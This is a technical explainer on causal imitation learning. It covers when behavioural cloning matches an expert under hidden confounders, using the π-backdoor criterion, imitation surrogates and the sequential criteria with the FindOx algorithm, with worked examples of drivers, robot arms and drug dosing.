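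Other kinds of test sometimes help. If the table did not vibrate, the two positions and two pushes would have exactly the structure of an example that Richardson and colleagues analyse. It still implies no independence among the four recorded variables, but it does imply that

Σ P(x2 | p1, x1, p2) P(x1 | p1), summing over the values x1 of the first push,

has the same value for every starting position p1. In causal terms, if somebody placed the part at p2 by hand, its earlier position would not affect the operator's second push. With the vibration included, even this equation need not hold.

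The demonstrations cannot test the most important arrows. No recording contains Y, so the data cannot show whether a hidden variable links the operator's pushes to the outcome. An independence test also cannot distinguish P1 → X1 from P1 ↔ X1, since either would make the position and the push statistically dependent. Richardson and colleagues note that, in general, infinitely many diagrams with hidden variables imply the same independences. Shao and colleagues say that data cannot definitively verify the noise horizon either, although indirect tests can cast doubt on a particular choice. They leave the designer to set an upper limit from knowledge of the task.

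### Learning the diagram from demonstrations

Causal discovery works in the other direction, from patterns in the data to the diagrams that could have produced them, so it has all the same limits. It also needs assumptions such as faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from d-separation in the diagram rather than from influences that happen to cancel out. Bareinboim and colleagues add that discovery methods rely on a preference for simple models, because a diagram with every possible arrow fits any data.

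Even if faithfulness holds, a discovery algorithm can fail to find any causal structure. In a four-variable example, Richardson and colleagues observe that FCI, a standard discovery algorithm that allows for hidden variables, would link every pair of variables and give no directions. It would therefore find nothing from the positions and pushes alone on the arm without vibration. Time order would supply the directions, but the designer already knew the time order. Experimental data can narrow the possibilities further, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, but ordinary demonstrations contain none.

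*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies causal discovery to robot demonstrations. It learns a graph of the causal links among the components of the observation and the action within a single time step. Such a graph can help a designer find observations that add nothing to the prediction of the action once others are known. In the arm example, however, restricting the analysis to one time step would leave out the first push, which links the status light to the second push. The light would still predict the second push even with the part's position held fixed, and a method that assumed no hidden common causes would have to account for this with an arrow between the light and the second push.

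## Testing the inputs of a single decision

A finished diagram lets a designer test a conditioning set before training anything. For a single decision X with an outcome Y, Zhang and colleagues call the test the π-backdoor criterion. A set Z passes if it meets two conditions:

- Z contains only usable inputs, which are variables that the recordings contain, that the learner will have when it acts, and that the action does not influence.
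- Z d-separates X from Y in the diagram that remains after deleting every arrow out of X.

A set of inputs that passes the test is admissible. Deleting the arrows out of the action X removes the paths through which X affects the outcome Y, so only backdoor paths are left to block. Pearl's criterion has the same blocking condition, but the π-backdoor criterion is used to obtain a policy rather than a formula for an effect, so it needs no data on Y.

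Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if an admissible set exists. The policy that matches the expert is then

π(x | z) = P(x | z),

which is ordinary behavioural cloning on the inputs in Z. The criterion changes which inputs the network receives and leaves the training method alone.

However, the policy must reproduce the whole distribution P(x | z). If an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a network that outputs the average steering angle will drive straight into it. Zhang and colleagues point out that standard supervised networks can fail this way even with the right inputs, because they return a single value.

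### Why the test works in both directions

Suppose Z is admissible. No backdoor path is open given Z, so among cases with the same z, seeing the expert choose x and forcing x from outside lead to the same distribution of outcomes. The expert's results are therefore

P(y) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | do(x), z), summing over x and z.

A policy that sets π(x | z) equal to P(x | z) leaves every term of this sum unchanged, so P(y | do(π)) = P(y). This extends the argument about the pedestrian in the braking example to any admissible set.

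The other direction is harder, because Zhang and colleagues have to show that if every set fails, some model that fits the diagram makes every possible policy fail. A small change to the braking diagram shows how. Suppose the car's wipers are worn and smear the windscreen, so that running them affects the outcome directly. This adds an arrow C → Y to the path X ↔ C ↔ Y. No conditioning set passes now, because a policy that ignores the wipers leaves X ↔ C → Y open, and a policy that uses them opens X ↔ C ↔ Y, where C is a collider.

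To build the model, leave out the pedestrian and let the two hidden events, U1 and U2, be fair coin tosses. Then set

- X = U1
- C = U1 ⊕ U2
- Y = X ⊕ C ⊕ U2

When the expert acts, each coin enters Y twice and cancels out, so Y is always 0. When a policy chooses X, U1 no longer enters through the action, and Y becomes X ⊕ U1. To keep Y at 0, the policy would have to choose X equal to U1. But its only input is C, the exclusive-or of two fair coins, which carries no information about either coin alone. Every policy therefore gets Y = 0 exactly half of the time.

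The general proof does the same thing for any diagram that fails. It first uses latent projection to remove every variable except the action, the outcome and the usable inputs. If X and Y remain connected after conditioning on all the usable inputs that influence the outcome, the connecting path must consist entirely of two-headed arrows. Zhang and colleagues then make the hidden cause behind each of these arrows a fair coin flip and set every other variable to the exclusive-or of its causes, so that the expert gets the same outcome every time and the learner gets it half the time.

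Real drivers don't brake this way. A failed test means that the diagram permits a model in which imitation is impossible, but imitation may still be possible under the real mechanism. Methods for diagrams without an admissible set exploit this possibility.

### One candidate settles whether any set will do

Twenty usable inputs give more than a million possible conditioning sets, but only one needs to be tested. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* proves that if any admissible set exists, then the usable inputs that are ancestors of X or Y form one. An ancestor of a variable is anything from which a chain of arrows leads to it. The proof by Zhang and colleagues already relies on the ancestors of Y. If the action X affects the outcome Y, this gives the same set, because every ancestor of X is then also an ancestor of Y.

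The rough reason is that an input that influences neither X nor Y can only block paths that a collider further along already blocks, so leaving it out opens no path. An input that does influence X or Y may be a collider, and including it may open a path. But leaving it out doesn't help, because that opens another path, through the input's own influence on X or Y, as with the worn wipers.

The whole test then takes four steps:

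1. List the usable inputs.
2. Keep those from which a chain of arrows leads to X or Y.
3. Delete the arrows out of X, and check whether the inputs that remain on the list block every path between X and Y.
4. If they do, clone the expert on them. If they don't, no conditioning set is safe in every model that fits the diagram.

In the original braking diagram, where the wipers work, step 2 keeps the pedestrian and drops the wipers and the dashboard light. Conditioning on the pedestrian blocks X ← W → Y, and leaving out the wipers keeps X ↔ C ↔ Y closed, so the set passes. If the candidate set is large, a smaller admissible set may still be worth finding, because a policy with fewer inputs needs fewer demonstrations. Fast algorithms can find the smallest one.

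Some diagrams can be settled at a glance. If a two-headed arrow joins X directly to Y, there is nothing in the middle to condition on, and the test fails. This happens with the robot arm's second push, because the operator knows which bin is full and the learner does not. (The first push raises a further problem, since its consequences depend on what the learner does next. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to several decisions.)

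The test always passes if the learner observes every direct cause of the expert's action X and no two-headed arrow points to X. Every backdoor path then leaves X through one of the direct causes. That cause has an arrow pointing to X, so it cannot be a collider on the path, and conditioning on it blocks the path. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the causal justification for behavioural cloning as usually practised.

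The same reasoning shows that adding inputs that the action does not influence cannot open a backdoor path in this case. An extra input can fail the graphical test only when the learner does not observe something that affected the expert's action. The dashboard light therefore passes the test when the learner also observes the pedestrian, although a trained network may still misuse the light.

### Inputs the expert had and the learner lacks

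The motorway driver from the first section reacted to a tail light T that the drone footage did not show, so the path X ← T → Y is open and the learner cannot block it. Latent projection replaces this path with X ↔ Y. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the same step as a change of viewpoint, in which an input hidden from the learner becomes a hidden confounder of the expert's action.

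The driver in that example always scored 1 and the clone scored 0.5. A cleverer policy would not help. Substituting T = Z ⊕ U into Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ T gives

Y = X ⊕ U,

so a policy succeeds only when its action differs from U. The footage variable Z is independent of U, and hence every policy that uses Z, or ignores it, scores exactly 0.5.

If we remove the arrow T → Y, the driver still reacts to the tail light, but the light no longer affects the outcome once the positions and speeds of the cars and the driver's action are fixed. {Z} is then admissible, and a clone trained on the footage matches the driver's performance without seeing the light. The clone won't brake at exactly the same moments as the driver, but for each value of Z it will brake as often as the driver does, and the outcome depends only on Z and the action.

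So a learner can sometimes do without an input that the expert used. It can also need an input that the expert ignored. Suppose the driver reacts only to the tail light, and the front car's speed drops after the light comes on. The outcome depends on that speed, and the footage records it. The open path is

X ← tail light → front car's speed → Y,

and the learner can block it only by conditioning on the speed, which never influenced the driver. The speed is a nuisance variable, yet leaving it out would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues tried a diagram in which the expert had hidden information and the learner had to use something the expert did not. Over 100 randomly generated models with yes-or-no variables, the expected outcome of the learned policy differed from the expert's by 0.0059 on average.

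Giving the policy only the inputs the expert used can therefore be a mistake, and so can giving it every available input.

### An extra input that makes the clone worse

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second mistake with another version of the motorway. The footage now also shows whether a car in the left lane brakes (N). Its driver reacts to the same tail light T as the driver the learner imitates, and also to the weather U, which affects the outcome Y but is not in the footage. N is therefore a collider on the path X ← T → N ↔ Y, as the wipers were in the braking diagram.

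In the simplest version, the front car's speed plays no part, and T and U are independent fair coin flips, so their four combinations are equally likely. The driver sets X = T, the left-hand car brakes only when T and U are both 1, and the outcome is good (Y = 1) when X differs from U.

| Tail light T | Weather U | Driver's action X | Left car brakes N | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
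| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The driver scores 1/2. A clone that ignores N chooses X by tossing a coin, and it scores 1/2 as well.

A clone that uses N does worse. When the left-hand car brakes, the clone copies the driver's X = 1, but U is also 1, so the outcome is bad, as it was for the driver. In the other three cases, the driver gets a good outcome in two because X and U are never both 1. The clone chooses X = 1 in a third of these cases without regard to U, which is also 1 in a third of them, so X and U differ with probability ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9. Since the left-hand car doesn't brake three-quarters of the time, the clone's overall score is ¾ × 4/9 = 1/3.

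Zhang and colleagues found these functions with an automated search for models in which using the extra input lowers the clone's score the most. In the resulting model, the coins come up 1 about 62% of the time. The clone that ignores N scores 0.472, the same as the driver, and the clone that uses N scores 0.292.

A later version of the example uses highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways. The learner had to choose its own car's speed, X, given the speed of the car in front, Z. The input set {Z} is admissible, but {Z, N} is not. Each policy was scored by summing the absolute differences between its outcome probabilities and the driver's. This distance was 0.0018 for the policy that used Z alone and 0.2937 for the policy that used both inputs. With two possible outcomes, a distance of 0.2937 means a gap of about 15 percentage points in how often the outcome is good.

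Only the two speeds in this experiment are real. Zhang and colleagues constructed the tail light by checking whether the driver's speed minus the front car's speed exceeded −0.4, a threshold they picked to give the light the 62% frequency from the search. They generated the weather at random and computed the left-hand car's braking and the outcome from the same functions as before. The experiment therefore confirms that an inadmissible input can do serious damage when the data are continuous and the policy is a trained network, but it doesn't show how often real traffic contains such an input.

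### Matching an expert without knowing what actions do

As the first section showed, a learner can match an expert's results without knowing what those results were. The effect of an action is identifiable if the diagram and the recorded data together determine its value. Zhang and colleagues show that imitability and identifiability can each hold without the other. An invented medical case illustrates their two examples.

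Suppose doctors choose the dose X of a drug at random. The dose determines W, the drug's level in the patient's blood, which affects Y, the patient's health years later. Nobody recorded Y.

X → W → Y

The effect of the dose on later health is not identifiable without data on later health. The doctors' performance is still imitable, because a learner that chooses each dose as often as they did will produce the same distribution of blood levels, and therefore of later health.

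Now suppose the recordings do include Y, but the doctors choose the dose according to the patient's frailty U, which also affects later health and which they never write down. This adds X ↔ Y. The effect of the dose is identifiable all the same, by what Pearl calls the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(w | x) Σ P(y | w, x′) P(x′), summing over w outside and x′ inside.

The first factor describes how the dose changes the blood level. Frailty affects the level only through the dose, so observed frequencies are enough to estimate it. The inner sum describes how the level changes later health. It compares patients who received the same dose x′, which blocks the path through frailty, and then averages over the doses.

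No admissible set exists, because X ↔ Y cannot be blocked. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use to show the failure, U is a fair coin and

- X = U
- W = X
- Y = U ⊕ (not W)

The doctors get Y = 1 for every patient because they always match the dose to the patient's frailty. A policy that cannot see frailty gets Y = 1 for half of them, whichever doses it gives. (The front-door formula needs data on every combination of dose and blood level, so we assume that W occasionally differs from X.) Computing the effect of each dose exactly would only confirm that each dose works for half of the patients, whereas the doctors succeeded because they knew which half.

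### Using the recorded probabilities

If the test fails, no single policy matches the expert in every model that fits the diagram. But the demonstrations rule out many of those models, which would have produced different data. Zhang and colleagues ask whether some policy matches the expert in every model that fits both the diagram and the recorded probabilities. They call this practical imitability. It holds whenever an admissible set exists, and sometimes when none does.

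The outcome is usually unrecorded, so the learner needs a proxy for it. Suppose the doctors recorded each patient's blood pressure S a month after treatment, but not the patient's health years later. Frailty influences both the dose and the blood pressure.

X → W → S → Y, with X ↔ S

No admissible set exists here either. The path X ↔ S → Y is open, and the policy cannot use S as an input because it comes after the dose. But if S carries all of the dose's influence on later health, then

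P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | s) P(s | do(π)), summing over s.

A policy that gives patients the same distribution of blood pressures as the doctors did will also give them the same distribution of later health. Zhang and colleagues call a variable with this property, here blood pressure, an imitation surrogate.

The graphical test for a surrogate S adds arrows to X from the inputs that the policy may use, and an imaginary dial that controls X. S passes if it d-separates the dial from Y. In the medical case, the drug must act through blood pressure, and frailty must have no other route to later health. If frailty had another route, the diagram would contain X ↔ Y, and conditioning on S, a descendant of the collider at X, would open the path from the dial through X to Y. Doctors who use blood pressure as a stand-in for long-term health may well doubt that frailty has no other route.

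The learner then has to find a policy that reproduces P(s). If the dose and the blood pressure each take two values, this is a single equation in one unknown. Let α be the probability that the policy chooses X = 1. Then

α = [P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))].

The front-door formula, with S substituted for Y, gives the two interventional probabilities. This requires that the dose affect blood pressure only through the level in the blood, and that frailty not affect that level directly.

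Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example for a recorded outcome, and it works equally well for a surrogate. Let A, E and U be independent binary variables that equal 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and set X = A ⊕ U, W = X ⊕ E and S = W ⊕ U. The expert gets S = 1 with probability 0.82. Always choosing X = 0 gives the same probability, while always choosing X = 1 gives 0.18. Solving the equation gives α = 0, so the learner should always choose 0, although the expert chose 1 in 18% of cases. A clone that also chooses 1 in 18% of cases gets S = 1 with probability 0.70.

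If A comes up 1 only 70% of the time, the expert's figure falls to 0.66, and the solution is to choose X = 1 25% of the time. The expert chose it 34% of the time, and a clone that does the same gets 0.60. In both versions, copying how often the expert took each action gives the wrong frequency of results, because the expert's choices depended on U.

The equation has a usable solution only if α is between 0 and 1, so the expert's P(S = 1) has to lie between the results of always choosing 0 and always choosing 1. An expert who benefits greatly from hidden information will often do better than either, and then no mixture will match. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 random models of this diagram and found a solution in about half of them. Where one existed, solving the equation gave outcomes that differed from the expert's by 0.0016 on average, compared with 0.0147 for plain cloning. The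 equation therefore helps, but cloning did little harm in a typical random model.

### The IMITATE procedure

Sometimes the effect of a policy on the surrogate can be computed only for policies that ignore certain inputs. For example, an input may be a collider between hidden causes, so that the data cannot determine the effect of any policy that uses it. The learner can then consider only policies that ignore that input. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate and a restricted set of policies whose effect on that surrogate is identifiable. They call this pair an "imitation instrument", which is unrelated to the instruments that Shao and colleagues use against additive noise.

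Their procedure, called IMITATE, searches for such a pair:

1. Choose a restricted set of inputs for which the effect of every policy on Y would be identifiable if Y had been recorded. Zhang and colleagues prove that no other restrictions can work.
2. Find a surrogate for policies with those inputs, taking one from which nothing can be removed. A larger surrogate would only add distributions to match.
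3. Check that the effect of these policies on the surrogate is identifiable from the recordings.
4. Look for a policy that gives the surrogate the same distribution as in the demonstrations. Return it if it exists, and otherwise try the next surrogate or the next set of inputs.

If IMITATE returns a policy, it matches the expert in every model that fits the diagram and the data. A matching policy might still exist when IMITATE fails to find one, because Zhang and colleagues prove only that the procedure is sound.

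The formulas become impractical when a variable such as W is an image, because they sum over all of its possible values. Zhang and colleagues instead train one neural network for each recorded variable, connecting the networks as in the diagram and using random inputs in place of the hidden causes. Once the networks generate data like the demonstrations, the learner tries out policies in the resulting model. The model can be wrong about the hidden causes and still give the right value for an identifiable effect, because that value is the same in every model that fits both the diagram and the data.

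Zhang and colleagues tested this on the same diagram as the medical case, using MNIST images of handwritten zeros and ones as the values of W. The distance from the expert's outcome distribution was 0.0634 for the causal method and 0.1900 for a clone that copied P(x). An exact solution existed, so the causal method's remaining error, which is far from negligible, comes from fitting the networks. They discarded three of the 16 training runs, in which the networks that generated the images had collapsed.

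Smaller tests without images used two groups of randomly generated models, one in which a matching policy existed and one in which none did. The average error in the expected outcome was 0.0030 in the first group and 0.0206 in the second. The learned policy often differed more from the correct one than these errors indicate. In the first group, its choice probabilities were off by 0.0788 on average, but this changed the expected outcome little when both actions had nearly the same effect.

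### Arrows that disappear in some situations

A causal diagram includes an arrow between two variables even if one influences the other only in some situations. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* shows how knowing when that influence is absent can help a designer identify where cloning is safe. In its main example, a driver adjusts to a speed limit that the recordings omit. The limit also affects how good a given speed is, so no admissible set exists. In heavy traffic, however, the driver goes as fast as the traffic allows, regardless of the limit. This closes the path through the limit, so cloning is safe in that context.

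The driver's overall performance is still not imitable, because the path remains open in light traffic. The paper proves that, for overall performance to be imitable, the π-backdoor test has to pass in every context after the arrows inactive in that context are deleted. In practice, this would mean using the clone only in heavy traffic.

The gain is larger if a different arrow is inactive in each context. Suppose the speed limit influences the driver only in light traffic, and influences the outcome only in heavy traffic, when the speed cameras are on. The ordinary diagram contains both arrows and fails the test. But in each kind of traffic one of the two arrows is missing, so a policy that conditions on the traffic is safe in both. Passing in every context is enough for imitability as long as the variables that define the context have no causes except one another. Without that condition,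 passing in every context is necessary but may not be sufficient.

Using the extra knowledge makes the test take much more computation. An ordinary diagram needs one d-separation check, but ten yes-or-no context variables can require 1,024. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every diagram. On random diagrams with hundreds of variables, just three context variables noticeably raised the share of imitable cases. The experimenters made these diagrams favourable, though, by giving each arrow an even chance of being inactive in some context.

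The same kind of knowledge can rescue a surrogate. In another of the paper's examples, a company sets a price, sales carry all of the price's influence on profit, and hidden demand affects both the price and sales. Sales are a surrogate for profit, but the effect of the price on sales is not identifiable. If the company ignores demand when it sets prices during a recession, then recession data show the effect of price on sales without confounding:

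The probability of s under the policy π is P(s | do(π)) = Σ P(s | x, c) π(x | c) P(c), where the sum is over the price x and the state of the economy c.

This formula applies the recession figures to good years as well. It is valid only if customers respond to a given price in the same way in recessions and good years, which is a strong assumption.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by using an admissible set in one context and a surrogate in another. The paper tests this on a synthetic model that has neither an admissible set nor an ordinary surrogate, with a reward of 0, 1 or 2. The expert earned 1.367 on average, and the policy from the combined method earned 1.358. A clone that copied only the overall frequency of actions earned 1.194, and one that also used the recorded cause of the expert's action did no better, earning 1.193.

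The published probabilities for this model also show the limits of aiming to match an expert. A policy that always chose X = 1 would earn about 1.40, more than the expert earned. The demonstrations do not show which outcomes are good, so a learner cannot use them to identify this better policy.

If the designer does know something about the reward, inverse reinforcement learning can use it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a version in which the designer specifies a family of possible reward functions, and the learner chooses the policy that performs best relative to the expert under the least favorable reward function in that family. In their example, a driver accelerates 90% of the time, and the designer knows only that the reward is proportional to a recorded quantity that acceleration raises. A clone accelerates as often as the driver, but the inverse method produces a policy that always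 accelerates, which earns a ninth more than the driver under any reward in the family.

Hidden confounders can also make this method's predictions wrong. In the simplified example from the first section, the driver gets full reward by always doing the opposite of a hidden signal, so the recordings show full reward after either action. A method that ignores confounding therefore predicts full reward for every policy, including those that get only half.

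## Testing the inputs of a sequence of decisions

The robot arm pushes every part twice, and how well the first push turns out depends on the second. A designer could run the π-backdoor test on each push separately, but each test would assume that the operator still makes the other push. When the learner makes both, the second push follows the learner's policy and starts from wherever the learner's first push left the part. The oldest graphical test for sequences of actions comes from medicine, and it checks for something slightly different from what matters for imitation.

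### A criterion for evaluating plans

*Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013), which dates from 1995, considers AIDS patients who receive two doses of the drug bactrim, X1 and X2, at different times. Bactrim prevents a common infection, and Z records whether the patient caught it between the doses. The doctor who chose X1 knew about the patient's earlier infections, U1, but the analyst has no record of them. The doctor who chose X2 looked at X1 and Z. The patient's immune status, U2, is also hidden and affects both the infection and survival, Y.

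Pearl and Robins want to work out the chance of survival under a plan, meaning a pair of doses fixed in advance. The infection influenced the second dose and shares a hidden cause with survival, so a fair comparison of second doses has to hold the infection constant. But the first dose affects the infection, so holding it constant while comparing first doses would hide part of their effect.

Their solution gives every action X_k its own set Z_k of variables to hold constant. The sets satisfy the sequential backdoor criterion if, for each k,

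- Z_k contains only recorded variables that X_k does not influence, and
- Z_k, together with the earlier sets and the earlier actions, d-separates X_k from Y in the diagram that remains after deleting the arrows out of X_k and the arrows into every later action.

The arrows into later actions disappear because a plan fixes those actions in advance, so nothing else influences them. In the medical case, an empty Z_1 and Z_2 = {Z} satisfy the criterion, and

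P(y | do(x1), do(x2)) = Σ P(y | z, x1, x2) P(z | x1), summing over the values z of Z.

Pearl's criterion for one action needed little change to become a test for imitation, so one might expect this one to carry over as well. It doesn't, as Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim showed in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, which they presented in 2021. Their counterexample has almost the same diagram as the medical case. U1 and U2 are fair coin tosses, and

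- X1 = U1
- Z = U1 ⊕ U2
- X2 = Z
- Y = not (X1 ⊕ X2 ⊕ U2)

When the expert acts, each coin enters Y twice and cancels out, so Y is always 1. The learner sees Z but neither coin. Since Z alone carries no information about U2, X1 ⊕ X2 matches U2 only half the time whatever the learner does, so the learner scores 0.5. Yet an empty Z_1 and Z_2 = {Z} still satisfy the sequential backdoor criterion.

The criterion is correct for fixed plans. Each of the four possible plans scores 0.5, and one could learn this from sufficiently varied records. But the expert scored 1 by reacting to U1 and Z, which no fixed plan can do. A learner that clones the second action using Z as an input also reacts to Z. This restores the arrow Z → X2, which the criterion had deleted, and opens the path X1 ↔ Z → X2 → Y, where the two-headed arrow stands for U1.

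### Adding the learner's rules to the diagram

Kumor and colleagues correct this by drawing the learner's later decisions into the diagram before testing an earlier one. The designer first proposes an input set Z_i for each action X_i, using only variables that come before that action. The sets satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion if every action X_i passes the following test:

1. Delete all arrows into the actions after X_i. Then draw an arrow to each of those actions from every variable in its own input set.
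2. If no chain of arrows now leads from X_i to Y, X_i passes.
3. Otherwise, delete the arrows out of X_i. X_i passes if Z_i d-separates it from Y.

The learner then clones each action on its own inputs, setting π_i(x_i | z_i) = P(x_i | z_i).

The robot arm failed the single-decision test because the operator knew which bin was full and the learner did not. Suppose a sign on the table now shows this to the wrist camera, so that C becomes a usable input. For the second push, the part's position P2 and the sign C block every backdoor path to the outcome. To test the first push, the designer replaces the arrows into X2 with arrows from P2 and C only. P1 and C then block every backdoor path from X1, so both pushes pass. (The clone copies the effects of the vibration along with the operator's intentions, so it matches the operator's results on a shaking table.)

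The proof that passing the test is enough works backwards from the last action. No actions follow it, so it is a single decision, and the earlier argument shows that replacing the expert's rule with P(x | z) leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. This gives a new model, represented by the redrawn diagram, in which the learner makes the last decision. The action before it can now be treated as a single decision too, so the same argument applies. The recorded probabilities remain correct throughout, because changing how a later action is chosen cannot alter what happened earlier. If an action no longer influences Y, any rule for choosing it leaves the distribution of Y unchanged.

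### When a later decision makes up for an earlier one

An action can pass step 2 even when the learner cannot imitate that action in isolation. Kumor and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract diagram, which fits the following invented story.

In the evening, a driver hears a weather forecast, which nobody records, and sets a phone reminder if it predicts frost. In the morning, the driver fits snow chains if the reminder appears. A thermometer shows the morning temperature. The trip goes well if the car has chains when it is freezing, or no chains when it is not.

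```
X1 → W → X2 → Y      setting the reminder → reminder appears → fitting chains → trip
Z → Y                freezing in the morning → trip
X1 ↔ Z               the forecast reflects the weather that is coming
```

Suppose the forecast predicts frost on half of the evenings and is right 90% of the time, whether or not it predicts frost. The driver's trips then go well 90% of the time.

The learner cannot imitate the evening decision because the path X1 ↔ Z → Y is open and the morning temperature is not available until the next day. It can only set the reminder at random on half of the evenings. The result then depends on which inputs it uses in the morning.

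| Inputs for fitting chains | Accuracy in predicting the driver's choice | Trips that go well |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 100% | 50% |
| Reminder and thermometer | 100% | 50% |
| Thermometer | 90% | 90% |

In the demonstrations, the driver always followed the reminder, so a clone that receives the reminder will follow it too. But the learner's reminders are random, so this clone fits chains at random. Adding the thermometer does not help, because the driver ignored it whenever the two conflicted. A clone that receives only the thermometer fits chains on 90% of freezing mornings and 10% of the others, just as the driver did. Because the trip depends only on the chains and the temperature, this clone's trips go as well as the driver's.

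In the diagram, choosing Z_2 = {Z} replaces the arrow W → X2 with Z → X2. No chain of arrows then leads from setting the reminder to the trip, so X1 passes at step 2. The morning decision does not depend on the evening's mistake or anything that followed from it, though the mistake is not undone.

If the morning decision were the only one, any non-empty combination of X1, W and Z would be admissible, but only {Z} makes it possible to imitate both decisions. The single-decision shortcut of testing all the usable ancestors at once therefore fails here. The tested set would include the reminder, and the result would wrongly be that imitation is impossible.

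The result also depends on when the temperature reading is available. If the driver could read the thermometer only after setting off, the learner would have nothing reliable to base the decision about chains on, and no policy would match the driver. If the reading were available in the evening, the learner could use it when setting the reminder, and the first decision would pass the test by d-separation.

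An early mistake can also destroy information that the later decision needs. Another construction by Kumor and colleagues works like a game with two boxes, each containing a coin that shows heads or tails at random, where only one box counts. The expert knows which one, opens it and calls what the coin shows. Just before the call, an announcement reveals which box counts, but by then each player has opened one box and may not open the other.

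The expert always wins. The learner opens the right box half the time and otherwise has to guess, so it wins at most three times in four. The diagram is the one for the snow chains plus a hidden link between the outcome and W, which is now the coin the player saw. Because of that link, the call has to depend on W. The choice of box therefore still influences the outcome, and the learner still cannot imitate that choice.

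### Why neither criterion implies the other

The snow-chain and coin-toss examples suggest that the two sequential criteria can disagree in either direction. Bareinboim and colleagues confirm this with two choices of inputs on a single diagram, in which Z influences both the outcome and a later variable W, and W shares a hidden cause with the second action.

In the first case, X1 has no inputs and X2 has the input Z. This satisfies the imitation criterion, because X1 no longer influences the outcome once X2 depends only on Z. It fails the criterion for plans, because a backdoor path from X1 through Z to Y remains open.

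Now give Z to X1 and W to X2 instead. This choice fails the imitation criterion, because W is a collider and a policy that conditions on it opens the path

X2 ↔ W ← Z → Y.

But it satisfies the criterion for plans, because that criterion includes the sets from earlier decisions when testing later ones. The test of X2 therefore holds both Z and W constant, and Z blocks the path. An analyst with complete records can condition on both, but a policy that receives only W at the second decision cannot condition on Z.

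The same difference explains why Pearl and Robins's definition allows Z_k to contain any recorded variable that X_k does not influence, including one that comes after X_k. This is harmless when analysing records of past treatment, but a policy choosing tonight's action cannot use tomorrow's temperature as an input.

The failure on Bareinboim and colleagues' diagram comes from a poor choice of inputs, since another choice works. In the coin-toss example, no choice of inputs passes.

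### Searching for inputs with FindOx

Even a single action can have too many possible input sets to check one by one, and with several actions the designer has to consider combinations of input sets.

Pearl and Robins faced a similar problem with plans. Their criterion keeps conditioning on earlier sets, so a bad choice of Z_1 can leave no valid Z_2. They prove that this never happens if every set is minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it would meet the criterion. Minimality doesn't help with imitation, where the choice for a later action can invalidate the choice for an earlier one. In the snow-chain example, {W} and {Z} are both minimal for the morning decision, but only {Z} works.

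FindOx, an algorithm by Kumor and colleagues, searches for inputs that separate as many earlier variables as possible from the outcome.

A confounded component is a group of recorded variables connected by hidden causes. Two variables belong to the same component if a path of only two-headed arrows joins them. In the snow-chain example, X1 and Z form one component, and W and X2 each form their own.

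The Markov boundary of a group of variables is the smallest set of other recorded variables that makes the group independent of all the rest. To find it from the diagram:

1. Start with the group and add its children, the variables to which it has direct arrows.
2. Add every other member of their confounded components.
3. Add the parents of all these variables, and then remove the original group.

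FindOx works backward in time through the diagram, starting from the outcome. It lists the variables whose influence on the outcome the learner can remove by following suitable rules for its later actions, along with the actions that remove it.

FindOx can add a variable to the list if all the variable's children are already listed and the earliest action among its descendants can make it irrelevant. To check the second condition, FindOx examines the variable's confounded component, which must not connect the variable to anything off the list that the action cannot condition on in time. FindOx can also add an action if it has a valid input set of its own.

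For the snow chains, the time order is X1, Z, W, X2, Y, so the search runs as follows. The last column gives the Markov boundary of the list at each stage, calculated with the arrows out of X2 deleted. This boundary is the input set found so far for fitting the chains.

| Variable | Joins the list? | Reason | Inputs for X2 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, the trip | no | It has no children and is not an action | none |
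| X2, fitting chains | yes | It is an action, and W blocks its backdoor paths | {W} |
| W, the reminder | yes | Its only child, X2, is on the list, and X2 can use X1 instead | {X1} |
| Z, the temperature | no | Its child, Y, is not on the list | {X1} |
| X1, setting the reminder | yes | Its only child, W, is on the list, and X2 can use Z instead | {Z} |

FindOx repeats the pass until nothing new joins. Here the list ends up with both actions on it, so imitation is possible.

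The algorithm then uses the list to choose inputs for each action. It takes the Markov boundary of the whole list, after deleting the arrows out of the actions, and adds the boundary actions, which are actions on the list with at least one child off it. Each action receives as inputs whichever of these variables come before it. In the example, the Markov boundary is {Z} and the only boundary action is X2, whose child is the trip. Neither Z nor X2 comes before X1, so setting the reminder has no inputs. Only Z comes before X2, so the thermometer is the only input for fitting chains.

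In the coin-toss example, FindOx puts only X2 on the list. It leaves out Z because the hidden coin U2 links Z directly to the outcome, and it leaves out X1 because X1 shares the hidden coin U1 with Z, which comes too late for X1 to use. In their technical report, Kumor and colleagues interpret this to mean that the expert has to keep control of the first action, but the learner can take over the second. If the expert sets X1 = U1 and the learner sets X2 = Z, Y is indeed always 1.

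Kumor and colleagues prove that FindOx returns the largest set of actions for which admissible inputs exist. If any action is missing from that set, they can construct a model that fits the diagram but in which the learner does not match the expert. The sequential π-backdoor criterion is therefore necessary and sufficient for imitability. FindOx runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most a fixed power of the diagram's size, but a control task with thousands of steps has a very large diagram. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* addresses this difficulty.

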